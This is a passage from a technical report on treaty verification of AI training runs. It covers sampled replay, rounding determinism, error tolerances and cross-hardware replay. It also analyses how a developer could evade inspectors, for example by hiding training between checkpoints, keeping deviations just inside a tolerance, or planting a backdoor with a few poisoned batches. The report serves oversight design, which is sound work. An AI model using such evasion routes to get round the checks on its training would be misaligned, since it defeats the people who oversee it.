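They also timed complete audits on a smaller model. Scoring cut the audit time by 49 and 67 percent in two tests with altered learning rates, and raised it by 38 percent in a test with skipped updates. These reductions are a best case, because the researchers set the number of draws knowing which steps they had altered, which a real inspector would not know. The scores also depend on figures that the developer reports and could smooth.

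When the budget is small, rounding can eliminate the random draws. If the rule is to take four fifths of the draws from the suspicious group, rounded up, then a budget of four draws goes entirely to that group, and a cheat who stays out of it is safe.

Statistical detectors did worse when a stretch of training was entirely invented. In *SciCheck*'s experiments, the cheater filled the gap with figures from its own honest steps plus some noise. The detectors rated a fake run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

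Shavit sees some value in keeping the tests secret, because the developer then has to commit to its record without knowing what the inspector will look for. The International Atomic Energy Agency likewise does not disclose all its methods for detecting nuclear activity. But a treaty partner may not accept secret criteria, and Xia and colleagues' protocol fixes the scoring rule before training starts. The safest approach is probably to re-run a random sample large enough to detect cheating by itself, plus a few suspicious segments. The random sample then protects against a cheat who knows the scoring rule.

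### One altered batch in 100,000

Sampling is weak against a violation that fits into a single step, because the chance of catching it equals the share of the run that the inspector re-runs, however the run is divided. Checking 298 single steps gives a 0.3 percent chance. Checking 258 segments of a hundred steps each gives 26 percent, but means re-running about a quarter of the run. A 95 percent chance would require re-running 95 percent of it. Jin and colleagues likewise find that re-running half of all the blocks has a 50 percent chance of catching tampering confined to one block. In *SciCheck*'s experiments, the chance of drawing one particular segment was between 1.5 and 12 percent.

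This matters most for backdoors, hidden behaviors that a model shows only in response to a particular trigger. Baker and colleagues warn that malicious training data could plant backdoors that undermine safety tests. Planting one may not take much data. Jin and colleagues refer to an experiment in which 1,401 poisoned examples were enough, and these would fit in two batches of the size used for OPEN-1B. That experiment involved fine-tuning, and a backdoor planted early in a long run might fade, but a developer could plant it close to the end.

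Poisoned text enters a model through its first layers, so an inspector worried only about data can re-run just those layers and cover more steps with the same compute. In Jin and colleagues' example, the 1,401 examples touch at least 22 blocks at the model's input, and checking a tenth of the input blocks catches the poisoning about 90 percent of the time. This depends on small batches, which spread the examples across more blocks. If the same examples fitted into two neighboring steps within one block, the same check would catch them only about 10 percent of the time.

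A cap on computation is much easier to enforce, because one hidden step adds only a hundred-thousandth of the total. A developer who wants to hide a tenth more training in the hypothetical run might do twice the declared work in a tenth of its segments, and 29 draws would probably expose it. The extra work would be even easier to catch if it were spread over every segment, since every segment would then fail the check.

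The developer could also try to hide all the extra training between two neighboring checkpoints, where random draws would probably miss it. But if the developer must send the inspector a commitment every 17 minutes, it has no time to do weeks of extra training on the declared cluster, and training done elsewhere would probably show up as an unusually large jump in the weights. This is a good reason to always re-run the segments with the largest jumps, in addition to those drawn at random. Shavit suggests that the developer could disclose the distances between checkpoints and prove them cryptographically without revealing the weights.

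### When a modest chance of detection is enough

A 95 percent chance of detection is a convention, and an inspector may not need it. The developers who matter here want to break the rule without anyone finding out. A government that no longer cares about getting caught can simply leave the treaty. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* borrows a condition for this case from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, who call such a cheat a covert adversary. Cheating does not pay if

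P × L > G

where P is the chance of getting caught, L is the loss that follows, and G is the expected gain from cheating.

If the loss from being caught is ten times the gain from cheating, the inspector needs only a little more than a 10 percent chance of detection to deter it. For a developer who falsified 1 percent of the run, 11 draws are enough, compared with about 300 for a 95 percent chance. A developer who takes a 10 percent risk on each of ten runs has a 65 percent chance of being caught at least once, and a single detection may be enough to wreck the agreement. Because the draws are random, a government can't rehearse for them the way it could practice an attack on a copy of the inspector's equipment until it worked reliably.

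The condition fails when the gain is large and the falsified share is tiny. A single poisoned batch has a 0.3 percent chance of discovery under step-level sampling, so the loss from being caught would have to be more than 300 times the gain. With a computation cap, the gain is better matched to the chance of discovery, because a developer who falsifies less of the run also gains less extra training.

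The argument's weak point is that the inspector controls only P. The loss depends on whether other governments respond, and it is smaller if the developer can blame a mismatch on faulty hardware. If a state believes that one secret model would give it a decisive military lead, the gain could be so large that no affordable number of draws would deter it. Jin and colleagues argue that a single detection permanently destroys a company's reputation, which is plausible for a cloud provider with many customers. Xia and colleagues more cautiously note that deterrence needs enforceable penalties and that they have not tested any.

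## Rounding differences: exact matching or a tolerance

An inspector can correctly re-run an accurately reported segment from the right checkpoint and still get slightly different weights. Computers keep a fixed number of digits and round after almost every operation, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions, which can differ between runs. Before any replay, the two sides have to agree on what a small mismatch means. They can use chips and software that always round the same way, so that any difference counts as a finding, or they can accept differences up to a tolerance.

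### Why the order of addition matters

Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it works from left to right, 100 + 0.4 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

Real chips do the same thing, but with more digits. The common 32-bit format holds 24 binary digits, which is enough for every whole number up to 16,777,216. If a chip adds 1 to that number twice, the result is still 16,777,216, but if it adds the two 1s together first, the result is 16,777,218.

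Training a language model consists largely of sums like these, with thousands of terms each. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for making training give identical results on different set-ups, explains what determines the order of the additions. The developer splits the batch, the weights and sometimes the passages themselves across many chips, and each split determines which partial sums a chip computes. A communication library then combines the partial sums in an order based on the size of the message, the number of chips and how cables connect them. Inside each chip, thousands of processing lanes share the work of a single sum. Software also chooses between several kernels (small programs that each carry out one operation on a chip), sometimes by timing them, so a second run may use a different kernel from the first.

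All of these choices can be fixed in advance. Atomic additions are harder to control because many lanes add to one shared total, each as soon as it finishes. The order depends on tiny differences in timing, so the result can differ between runs with the same setup. Rhyner and colleagues say these additions are common in the backward pass of attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to the others.

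To see how much the split matters, they ran a model with 8 billion weights on four chips instead of two and kept everything else the same. Repeating the run on two chips gave the same result bit for bit, but moving to four changed some of the model's predictions even before training began. The number of changed predictions was 18 times higher with a 4-bit number format than with the more usual 16-bit one. Developers have good reason to adopt 4-bit training because it saves memory and computation, so rounding differences may become a bigger problem for inspectors.

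Random numbers cause a related difficulty. A chip's generator spreads its work over parallel lanes, so the same seed can put the same numbers in different places on different chips. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* describes an analysis that the researcher Will DePue published in November 2026. In DePue's simplified example, one lane fills positions 1, 49 and 97 when there are 48 lanes, but positions 1, 41 and 81 when there are 40. DePue found starting values that had survived training in two DeepSeek models. An Nvidia H100 chip reproduced the values from the older model, and a newer B300 chip reproduced nearly all of the values he selected from the other, but neither chip could reproduce both sets.

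Shavit wants inspectors to regenerate a run's initial weights from a seed. They would need either the chip model that first generated the weights or a generator that computes each value from only the seed and the value's position, like the one used for OPEN-1B. The dependence on hardware can also help inspectors, because surviving initial weights are a clue to whether the developer used the chips it declared. But DePue's analysis is self-published, and it can identify only the chip that created the initial weights, which may not be the chip that did the training.

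### Repeatable on one set-up or on many

Donaghy and colleagues call a computation deterministic if it gives the same result every time on the same machine with the same software, and reproducible if it gives the same bits on different hardware, though people often use the two words interchangeably. Many frameworks have a deterministic mode, but it doesn't make results match across different chips.

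Rhyner and colleagues add a case in between, where the chips are the same but the developer splits the work across them differently. Plain determinism is enough for an inspector who can copy the whole set-up, including the split. An inspector with 1,000 chips cannot split a 100,000-chip job the original way, so it needs either results that do not depend on the split or a way to imitate the original order of additions. If its chips come from another maker, it needs full reproducibility.

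### Exact matching on the same hardware

If the inspector can match the developer's hardware and both sides use deterministic settings, no tolerance is needed. The inspector re-runs the segment, hashes the final state, and compares the hash with the one the developer committed to. If the hashes differ, the declaration may be false, it may omit a software detail, or a chip may have made an error. Exact matching also makes it possible to check single steps, which takes less computation.

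vLLM's *Reproducibility*, a guide from the makers of a program for running language models, lists the settings for Megatron, Nvidia's software for training large models. The user turns on deterministic mode, fixes the method that chips use to combine their partial sums, forbids non-repeatable kernels in one of Nvidia's libraries, fixes the working memory of another and uninstalls one fast attention kernel. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* describes a similar mode for AMD's chips. It says that fixing the random seeds adds little overhead, and discusses performance trade-offs for stricter determinism.

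Exact matching now slows training less than it used to. In October 2026 Nvidia's engineers described bitwise-deterministic pretraining (the main stage of training) in Megatron Core, and Rhyner and colleagues give its reported slowdown as 2 percent. For the invented run, that would add about five and a half hours to 11.6 days. This is the developer's fastest way to get exact matching, but it is guaranteed only for repeated runs of the same configuration, not for a different split or another maker's chips.

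Other developers have found that determinism slows training much more. MegaCpp's *Determinism and bit-exact runs*, one team's account of its own practice, says that the team gave up deterministic settings for production runs because they made the backward pass of attention intolerably slow, but kept them for small, targeted runs. This is a single account and gives no figure for the slowdown, but it fits with what Rhyner and colleagues say about atomic additions. They also list FoldAttention, a newer attention kernel that its developer reports is repeatable with almost no overhead, so this obstacle may be going away.

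Making the results independent of the split adds more overhead. With CertiSum, a training step on larger inputs takes 12 to 60 percent longer than an ordinary step in the same 4-bit format, though the extra time also makes results match between AMD and Nvidia chips. The order of the training data has to stay the same too. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) describes a tool that delivers identical batches whatever the number of chips, as long as the recipe for preparing the data doesn't change. This is useful to any developer whose cluster loses chips during a run, even without inspections.

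### Is determinism a burden on developers?

Readers argued about exact matching in the comments on Cankaya's working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, on the forum LessWrong. One commenter called the requirement "a stack-wide re-engineering nightmare". Exact replay needs every part of the system to be repeatable, including the framework, the math libraries, the communication between chips, the custom kernels and the data pipeline. Some operations have no repeatable version, vendors keep much of the code closed, and any software update can break the match without anyone noticing. The commenter expected the requirement to slow down most honest work and push serious developers toward unmonitored hardware.

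A defender of the draft replied that determinism is already normal for inference, citing three widely used programs and the inference code for DeepSeek's V4 model, which they said gives the same answer regardless of which other requests the chip is handling. In their own tests, only atomic additions gave results that truly varied from run to run. An inspector would need to know the order in which the chips add numbers, but the defender thought this would reveal almost no trade secrets.

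The commenter conceded the point about inference but maintained the objection for training, where determinism is not the default. When a developer keeps checkpoints, an inspector can start from any of them, so a sampled check can take little compute even though each training step depends on the one before. The commenter had said this dependence ruled out such a check.

The Nvidia figure is a fairly good answer to the commenter's concern about cost, at least for a developer who uses Nvidia's software with few changes. It is weak evidence about a laboratory with many kernels of its own, as the leading laboratories probably have. The worry about updates seems overstated. A developer would only have to freeze its software during a declared run and archive that version with the record, and it could update freely before the next run. That would still annoy engineers who like to fix performance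 problems mid-run, and each such fix would have to go into the log.

Developers also want determinism for their own reasons. Without it, an engineer who sees an odd result can't easily tell a bug from a rounding difference. vLLM (2025) says that reinforcement learning amplifies tiny numerical differences and can become unstable, and it demonstrated steadier training when the text-generating and training programs agreed bit for bit. So a treaty requiring determinism would push developers in a direction many were already taking, although it would require full determinism by a deadline.

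### Measuring the difference

If exact matching is not available, the inspector needs a number for how far apart two sets of weights are. *SciCheck* uses

e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

where w is the committed state at the start of the segment, w′ is the committed state at the end, and ŵ is where the inspector's own replay ends. The bars stand for ordinary distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences over all the weights. An exact match gives e = 0. If a developer skipped the segment and filed the same checkpoint as both its start and its end, then e = 1, because the declared weights are off by the whole distance that training should have moved them. The segment passes if e is below the tolerance, δ.

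Rounding differences between honest runs tend to grow with the length of the segment. A difference in the first step shifts the weights a little, the second step computes its gradient at the shifted weights, and each later step adds some rounding of its own. If these differences simply added up in random directions, a segment of 100 steps would end about ten times as far off as a single step. But training can also magnify an existing gap. At 2 percent per step (an invented figure), the first difference would be about seven times as large after 100 steps and about 400 million times as large after 1,000, although in practice the gap would stop growing once the two runs had fully diverged. Short segments therefore allow a tighter tolerance, but the developer has to store more checkpoints.

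### Setting the tolerance from honest repeats

A tolerance has to be wide enough that honest developers pass. In *SciCheck* the inspector first trains its own reference model, re-runs 50-step segments of that training run, and records the largest error. The tolerance is ten times that error or 0.0001, whichever is larger.

This gave usable results on two of the three kinds of model in the experiments, and no honest run of either kind failed the check. The third kind, an image classifier, uses convolutions, which GPUs do not always round the same way. Its tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, depending on the reference run. Since the tolerance is ten times the honest error, the honest errors ranged from 0.5 to 8.4 percent of the distance the weights had moved. A tolerance of 0.84 would accept a segment whose declared end was off by most of that distance. The partly fabricated segment that passed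 the check had an error of 0.58, below its tolerance of 0.65.

The loose tolerances did not prevent false alarms either, and about 3 percent of honest image-classifier runs failed the replay check. These false alarms disappeared when the researchers repeated part of the experiment with new reference runs, so the outcome seems to depend heavily on which reference run the inspector gets. A 3 percent rate is serious for a treaty because a developer who declared 20 honest runs would have a 46 percent chance of failing at least once.

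False alarms also help cheats. Inspectors get used to dismissing mismatches of the usual size, so a cheat who keeps its deviations within that range can escape detection even when the sample includes them. The LessWrong commenter made this argument about the AI agents that Cankaya's draft would use to screen workloads, but it also applies to replay. Cankaya's draft acknowledges the problem and asks for testing, before anyone relies on the system, to find out which false alarms are typical and what causes them. Exact matching would eliminate the mismatches caused by ordinary rounding, which may be the best argument for accepting the engineering work.

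Training a full reference model is also infeasible for large runs. *SciCheck* re-runs the ten sampled segments of a submission in under a second and a half, but the whole check requires 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as training the model again, mostly because of the reference run. In the invented run, training a reference would mean repeating all 100,000 steps, the work that sampling is supposed to avoid.

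A cheaper method would be to re-run each sampled segment several times and measure how much the results vary. But this measures only the noise on the inspector's chips, and the developer's cluster may be noisier. If the two sides also measure noise on that cluster, the developer has an incentive to run noisy software there, because more noise would earn it a wider tolerance. A treaty that allowed a tolerance would therefore still need to require deterministic settings wherever they exist, so that the tolerance has to cover only the noise those settings can't remove.

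### What a tolerance leaves open

Each replay starts from a checkpoint that the developer supplied, so it does not correct any deviation introduced in earlier segments. Small deviations that each pass the check can therefore add up.

In the worst case, every segment deviates by almost the full tolerance δ in the same direction. If each of N segments moves the weights by a distance d, the total deviation can approach N × δ × d. For comparison, if the honest movements in 1,000 segments pointed in unrelated directions, the weights would end up only about √1,000 × d, or 32d, from where they started.

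| Tolerance δ | Largest total deviation over 1,000 segments | Compared with 32d |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (the minimum in *SciCheck*) | 0.1d | 0.3% |
| 0.01 | 10d | 32% |
| 0.05 (tightest for its image classifier) | 50d | 1.6 times |
| 0.84 (loosest for its image classifier) | 840d | 27 times |

These are upper limits, and real training probably stays well below them. Weights usually drift in somewhat consistent directions, so an honest run ends further from its start than 32d and the deviation is smaller by comparison. Later training may also undo part of a deviation, especially if the deviation makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. It would be much less likely to undo a change that never affects those predictions, such as a hidden response to a rare trigger.

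Rounding errors in an honest run use up very little of this room. If each error were a tenth of the tolerance, in line with *SciCheck*'s safety margin, and the errors pointed in random directions, they would add up to about 3δd over 1,000 segments. A deliberate deviation could reach 1,000δd, roughly 300 times as much.

Sampling more segments does not help, because all of them pass, but checking the direction of the errors might. Honest errors should mostly cancel out when the inspector adds them up across the sampled segments, while errors pushed steadily in one direction would not. *SciCheck* would miss such a push because it compares only the largest single error with the tolerance. Adding up the errors would not be conclusive, since some honest differences between two clusters may also lean consistently one way, but it would prevent a cheat from achieving the worst case in the table.

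Measuring one distance over the whole model leaves a second gap, because a large change to a few weights can have almost no effect on that distance in a model with a trillion weights. Separate limits for each layer would narrow this gap, but there would be more numbers to calibrate and more chances for a false alarm.

### Whether the slack is enough to matter

Accidental differences seem to be harmless. *MoE Pretraining* (2026), which studies models made of many specialist sub-networks, finds that changing the split across chips gives a different model of the same quality. This reassures developers but doesn't tell an inspector much, because a cheating developer would choose its deviations and want the model to seem normal.

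Crude tampering shows up even under a loose tolerance. In *SciCheck*'s experiments, the cheater flipped the sign of 10, 30 or 50 percent of the gradient values, or corrupted the same shares of the training data. Every tampered run failed the replay check, because the tampering affected every step and pushed every sampled segment over the limit.

Cases between these two are mostly untested. *SciCheck* did not test a cheater who knows the tolerance and works within it, and lists such adaptive cheating as future work. Baker and colleagues also describe detecting code and data designed to fool partial re-execution as an unsolved research problem.

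Backdoors are the main worry here because they take so little data to plant. Donaghy and colleagues argue that approximate checks could miss them. In a batch as large as OPEN-1B's, a single passage is one of 1,152, and in a segment of 100 steps it is one of about 115,000. A change that small could easily fall within a tolerance of 1 percent, even if the inspector sampled the segment containing it. With exact matching, the altered passage would change the hash.

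A tolerance is probably good enough for enforcing a cap on total computation, because a violation would take a lot of extra training, which moves the weights a long way. Passing such a check is much weaker evidence that no one slipped a small amount of forbidden data into the run. No one has tested how weak at a scale that matters, by training a language model with every segment kept just inside a realistic tolerance and seeing what the developer can make it learn.

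## Re-running a large cluster's work on a small one

Exact matching is harder when the inspector's cluster is much smaller than the developer's, because the smaller cluster can't split the work in the same way. Building a bigger inspection cluster would not be easy, because both parties to a treaty would have to be able to guard it. Baker and colleagues say that even small clusters that rivals can secure together still have to be built.

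### How chips share a training step

A developer can divide a training step among chips by data, by layer or within a layer. When the step is divided by data, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its share of the batch, and the groups then add up their gradients. Dividing by layer (pipeline parallelism) puts the early layers on some chips and the later layers on others, and the chips pass intermediate results between them. Dividing within a layer (tensor parallelism) splits the layer's matrices into slices, so that each chip computes part of the same calculation.

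Nvidia's Megatron Core can also divide the work by parts of a passage and by expert. Experts are specialist sub-networks, and a small routing network sends each token to a few of them. Large runs combine several methods. The default setup in Nvidia's *Stage 0*, a guide to training a model with 550 billion weights, uses 768 chips and divides the layers into 12 parts, the matrices into 2 and the experts into 32.

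| Division | What each chip or group gets | What the inspector has to imitate |
|---|---|---|
| By data | A full copy of the model and part of the batch | Each group's share of the batch, and the order in which the groups add their gradients |
| By layer | Some of the layers | The order in which small batches pass through and their gradients add up |
| Within a layer | A slice of the layer's matrices | Where the developer cut each long sum, and the order in which the chips joined the pieces |
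| By passage | Part of each passage | Where the cuts fell in the sums that attention computes |
| By expert | Some of the experts | Which tokens went to which expert |

Division by data is the easiest to imitate. All the groups start a step with the same weights, and no group uses anything from another until they add their gradients. A small cluster can therefore compute each group's gradients in turn and add them at the end. To match the original result bit for bit, it has to give each imitated group the same data and add the gradients in the same order.

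### A data stream that ignores the size of the cluster

OPEN-1B is the most complete public design for this kind of replay. Donaghy and colleagues built the model at the company Gensyn, which released it in September 2026. They trained it on 48 Nvidia H100 chips, in six servers of eight.

Ordinary data-loading software gives each chip its own files and its own random generator, so a run on one chip would train on different batches from a run on 48. OPEN-1B fixes the order of the data before dividing it among the chips. One random generator picks which source (such as web pages, code or mathematics) supplies the next document. A second shuffles the files within each source, and a third shuffles the documents within each file. All three start from values fixed for the run, including a seed of 42.

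The software then joins the documents end to end, with a marker after each, and cuts the text into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens. Each window is one token longer than the passage the model reads, because the model also has to predict the token after the passage. With 48 chips, chip number r takes every window whose number leaves a remainder of r when divided by 48. An inspector with the seed and the files can regenerate any batch and work out which chip handled each part.

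### One step, replayed on one chip

In the main part of the run, each chip handled 24 passages per step, in six small batches of four. An inspector with a single chip would replay the step like this:

1. It loads the weights, the optimizer state and the position in the data stream from just before the step.
2. It imitates the first chip of the first server by computing the gradients of that chip's six small batches and adding them in their original order.
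3. It does the same for the second chip and adds the result to a running sum, then continues through the eighth. At any moment it needs only this running sum and the gradient it is working on.
4. It divides the sum by eight to get the first server's average, sets that aside, and repeats the procedure for the other five servers.
5. It combines the servers in pairs, as the cluster did. It adds server 1 to server 2 and server 3 to server 4, then adds those two results together. Finally it adds servers 5 and 6 and joins their sum to the rest.
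6. It divides by six to get the average over the servers, lets the optimizer update the weights, and compares the hash of the new state with the published one.

A cluster adds in pairs so that many servers can work at once. An inspector that added the six averages from left to right would get different rounding errors. The inspector can start combining the averages before it has all six. It merges two sums as soon as they cover the same number of servers, so it never holds more than three at a time, and it can store on disk any it isn't using.

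CPUs and Nvidia GPUs can produce results that differ in the last digit when they divide by a number such as six, so the cluster and the inspector both multiply by a precomputed reciprocal instead.

The developer has to prepare for such a replay before training starts. Donaghy and colleagues found that adding the shares on one device came within about one part in 100 billion of the result from Nvidia's standard communication library, but did not match it exactly. So they replaced the library's method within each server. With their method, the chips exchange pieces of their gradients without adding them, and each chip then adds the pieces it has received in order of chip number.

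The inspector has to know that the cluster had six servers with eight chips each. If the developer had switched to four servers halfway through the run, the data stream would have stayed the same but the grouping of the sums would have changed, so the log would have to record the switch.

The inspector also needs to know about exceptions to the normal update rule. OPEN-1B's training code skips five weight updates whenever the gradient is unusually large, which happened twice. An inspector who started a replay partway through one of those five-step stretches would apply an update that the cluster had skipped, unless the saved state included the number of skips remaining.

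### What this cost OPEN-1B

Gensyn runs its calculations with RepOps, its own library of mathematical operations, which gives bit-for-bit identical results on Nvidia chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors. Every device adds numbers in the same fixed order. Some devices can multiply and add in a single operation that rounds once, but RepOps always uses two operations and rounds twice. Apple's graphics chips treat extremely small numbers as zero, so RepOps makes the other devices do the same. In general, RepOps matches the least capable device, so faster devices lose some speed.

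To measure the computational overhead, Donaghy and colleagues trained the same model with ordinary PyTorch, the most common training framework, and with RepOps in two number formats. None of these tests included hashing.

| Servers (8 chips each) | PyTorch, 16-bit (tokens per second) | RepOps, 16-bit | RepOps, 8-bit | PyTorch's lead over 8-bit RepOps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288,000 | 23,600 | 42,100 | 6.8 times |
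| 2 | 534,000 | 46,800 | 82,700 | 6.5 times |
| 4 | 923,000 | 91,800 | 159,700 | 5.8 times |
| 6 | 1,136,000 | 129,100 | 217,500 | 5.2 times |

With both using the 16-bit format bf16, RepOps was about 12 times slower than PyTorch on one server. The developers trained OPEN-1B mostly in 8-bit numbers to recover some of that speed. The gap narrows on more servers because communication takes up a larger share of PyTorch's running time, and this cluster had a slow network.

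Hashing the whole state after every step took about 6 more seconds, or 21 percent of the time per step on six servers. Hashing took up more than five of the run's 27.8 days of training. The whole project took 29.5 days, including stoppages. At the speed in the table, PyTorch would have processed the same 400 billion tokens in about four days. Most of the hashing time went on copying data from the chips to the servers' ordinary processors, and the developers expect hashing on the chips themselves to remove nearly all of it.

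Little of the slowdown seems to come from the features that let one chip imitate many. In a separate test, adding gradients between six servers in a fixed order took 2.8 seconds, against 0.8 seconds with Nvidia's library, and a step took 28 seconds. PyTorch's speed advantage was largest on a single server, where no gradients pass between servers. Most of the slowdown must therefore come from the mathematical operations, which RepOps designs to give the same results on different kinds of hardware. An inspector with matching hardware wouldn't need this, so its slowdown might be much smaller, closer to the 2 percent reported for Nvidia's deterministic mode. Nobody has yet shown that mode working with the imitation features on a cluster of a different size.

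The finished model is weak for its size. It averages 50.1 on a standard set of ten tasks, while OLMo 2 1B, an open model with a similar design, averages 61.5. Donaghy and colleagues attribute the gap to OPEN-1B's training on a tenth as many tokens, a number they kept small partly because training was slow. The 8-bit format may also have contributed. When they trained the same design in 16-bit PyTorch on the same batches, its final loss differed by about 0.2 from OPEN-1B's, which was about 2.6.

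### Who made the library, and what they tested

Gensyn made most of OPEN-1B's files public but describes RepOps as proprietary in its paper. An inspector who used RepOps would depend on a developer's software, and a replay can't reveal a fault in a library that both sides use, because both runs would contain the same error. A rival government would probably want to read the source code or write its own version.

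Gensyn also has a commercial stake in the idea. Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing* describes a network of prediction markets that uses AI models to settle bets. The network relies on Gensyn's software to give identical results on any supported hardware, and part of the trading fees goes toward buying back the network's crypto token.

The evidence for replay on one chip is also limited. The developers tested repeatability by comparing results after each restart, but only on the 48-chip cluster. They don't report the result of a replay on one device or how long one takes. Rhyner and colleagues note that the paper claims repeatability for any number of devices but reports no replay on a different number. The files are public, so anyone with a suitable computer can test the claim.

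### How long an inspector would wait

One server of eight H100 chips processed 42,100 tokens a second, so a single chip should process about 5,300. At that speed, a main-stage step of about 4.7 million tokens would take one chip 15 minutes, compared with 28 seconds on the cluster. This estimate leaves out the time to move partial sums to and from disk.

At that speed, replaying the whole run on one H100 would take about two years and five months. Donaghy and colleagues propose sharing the job among volunteers. The public checkpoints divide the run into about 810 segments, so 810 people with an H100 each could check one segment apiece in about a day. The last segments would take about two days because their batches are twice as large. A volunteer who wanted to check only one step would usually have to replay everything from the previous public checkpoint, which would take about 13 hours on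 average. A treaty inspector could avoid this replay if the developer regenerated the state just before each chosen step.

The larger batches also affect how an inspector should sample steps. OPEN-1B's training run processed the last tenth of its tokens in only 5 percent of its steps, so an inspector who draws steps uniformly at random would check the end of the run half as much as its share of the computation warrants. To enforce a cap on computation, the inspector should draw each step with probability proportional to the number of tokens it processes.

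The waiting time for the invented run depends on the size of the inspector's cluster. The table uses the sample sizes needed for a 95 percent chance of catching a developer who falsified 1 percent of the steps.

| Inspector's chips | One step | 298 single steps | 258 whole segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.8 hours | 35 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | 3.5 days | 300 days |
| 10,000 | 100 seconds | 8 hours | 30 days |

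An inspector with 1,000 chips needs single-step checks, because an inspection that takes three and a half days could finish before the developer releases the model, while one that takes 300 days would probably end long after.

The times in the table assume that work spreads perfectly over the smaller cluster. When the work is divided by data, the re-run may be even faster than the table shows. In Gensyn's tests with PyTorch, each chip did 52 percent more work on one server than on six because it spent less time communicating. A faster network would shrink that advantage.

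Other ways of dividing the work make the estimate less favorable. Suppose the developer in the invented run used 125 groups of 800 chips, with each group holding one copy of the model. The inspector could set up one group on 800 of its 1,000 chips and imitate the 125 groups one after another. The layout inside the group would match the developer's exactly, so the inspector would have to imitate only the division by data. A step would take about 21 minutes instead of 17, because 200 chips would sit idle, and 298 steps would take a little over four days.

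If the developer used groups of 1,250 chips instead, the inspector's cluster would be too small to hold one. The inspector would then also have to imitate the cuts inside the model, which is much harder. A treaty could avoid this by capping group size or giving the inspector enough chips for the largest declared group.

### What nobody has shown at the largest scale

OPEN-1B has 1.6 billion weights, and its training run simply split the data across all the chips in the cluster. Frontier models are hundreds of times larger and divide the work among chips in more complicated ways.

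Memory is the most predictable difficulty. OPEN-1B's weights and optimizer state take about 16 gigabytes, which fits easily in an H100's 80 gigabytes. The invented model's state takes 12 terabytes, the memory of 150 such chips, not counting gradients or intermediate results. An inspector with 1,000 chips would have enough memory, but one with 100 would have to keep moving parts of the model between the chips and slower storage, so the work would take longer than the table's first row shows. Each group's gradient would take 4 terabytes in 32-bit numbers. Pairwise addition also saves memory, because an inspector imitating 125 groups would hold at most seven of these sums at a time, or 28 terabytes, instead of the 500 terabytes needed to hold all the gradients.

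Replay of tensor and pipeline parallelism has so far been tested only in part. *A Distributed View from a Single GPU* (2026) describes *RankLens*, which replays one chip's part of a distributed job on a single chip. For a model with 10 billion weights on 64 chips, divided both by layer and within layers, the replay's main exchanges of training data matched those of the real job in type and number. The test did not check the numbers inside the messages, so it is evidence that one chip can follow the structure of such a job, but not that it would reach the same weights.

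Rhyner and colleagues came closer to what an inspector needs, with a method that doesn't imitate the original layout. CertiSum keeps partial sums exact and rounds only after the last one arrives, so the result doesn't depend on how the developer divided the work. They trained a model with 8 billion weights for 200 steps and changed the layout every 40, going from one chip to four divided by data, then two divided by passage, four divided within layers, and two divided by data. The loss matched that of an uninterrupted one-chip run at every step, and the saved states were identical. When they used ordinary sums in the same 4-bit format, the loss started to differ at the first change of layout, and the gap reached 4.2 percent. This is strong evidence for the principle, though the test used at most four chips and did not include a mixture-of-experts model.

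In models that route tokens to experts, a rounding difference in the last digit can send a token to a different expert when two score almost equally, and that expert's output may be quite different. Some systems also limit how many tokens each expert processes, so a token's routing can depend on which other tokens are grouped with it. An exact replay would reproduce all of this if it kept the original grouping. An inspector who instead accepted results within a tolerance would have to expect occasional large differences even from an honest developer.

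There is some evidence that developers can control rounding in larger systems. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues) describes a debugging tool that compares two training runs bit by bit and finds the first operation where they differ. ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, uses the tool on its production training, where it has helped diagnose more than twenty problems, including silent errors made by chips. But comparing two large runs is easier than reproducing one on a fraction of the chips.

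Asynchronous training would be the hardest to replay. In all the layouts above, the chips wait for the combined gradient before they start the next step. Asynchronous methods instead apply each update when it arrives, which suits clusters that are far apart or have chips of different speeds. The result then depends on network delays, which fixing the random seed does not reproduce. An inspector could still replay such a run if the developer logged the order in which updates arrived and the version of the weights used to compute each one. The developer would have to commit to that log as part of the record, and no published replay system has been tested with such a log on a large model.

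## Inspectors and developers with different chips

An inspector can avoid most rounding differences by re-running a segment on the same model of chip that the developer used. This is much harder between rival countries. An American developer would probably train on Nvidia or Google chips, while a Chinese developer might use Huawei's Ascend chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 and has changed the rules several times, so Chinese inspectors could not count on buying the chips an American developer uses. New chip models also appear every year or two, so an inspector's stock would soon be out of date.

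Chips from two makers can give different results even when they add the same numbers in the same order. The matrix units that do most of the arithmetic in training, which Nvidia calls tensor cores, add several products at once. According to *Hawkeye* (2026), a paper on reproducing the rounding of GPUs, each design has its own way of adding them and its own internal number format. Rhyner and colleagues measured the effect by training a model with 8 billion weights on AMD and Nvidia chips, using each maker's ordinary software for 4-bit matrix work. Both runs used the same starting weights and the same text, but their losses differed from the first step. Over 200 steps, the median gap in loss was 0.75 percent on educational web pages and 1.19 percent on computer code, and the largest gaps were 13 and 20 percent. A tolerance wide enough to accept these gaps would also leave a developer plenty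 of room to cheat.

The two sides also distrust each other's chips. An inspector has to consider that a chip from the developer's country might return the declared result without doing the training. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* treats any chip that a country did not make itself as untrusted, even after inspection. Researchers have built back doors into chips by altering the impurities in the silicon during manufacture. This adds no parts and is nearly impossible to see with an electron microscope. Arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust for checking nuclear warheads, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

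### A facility with every party's chips

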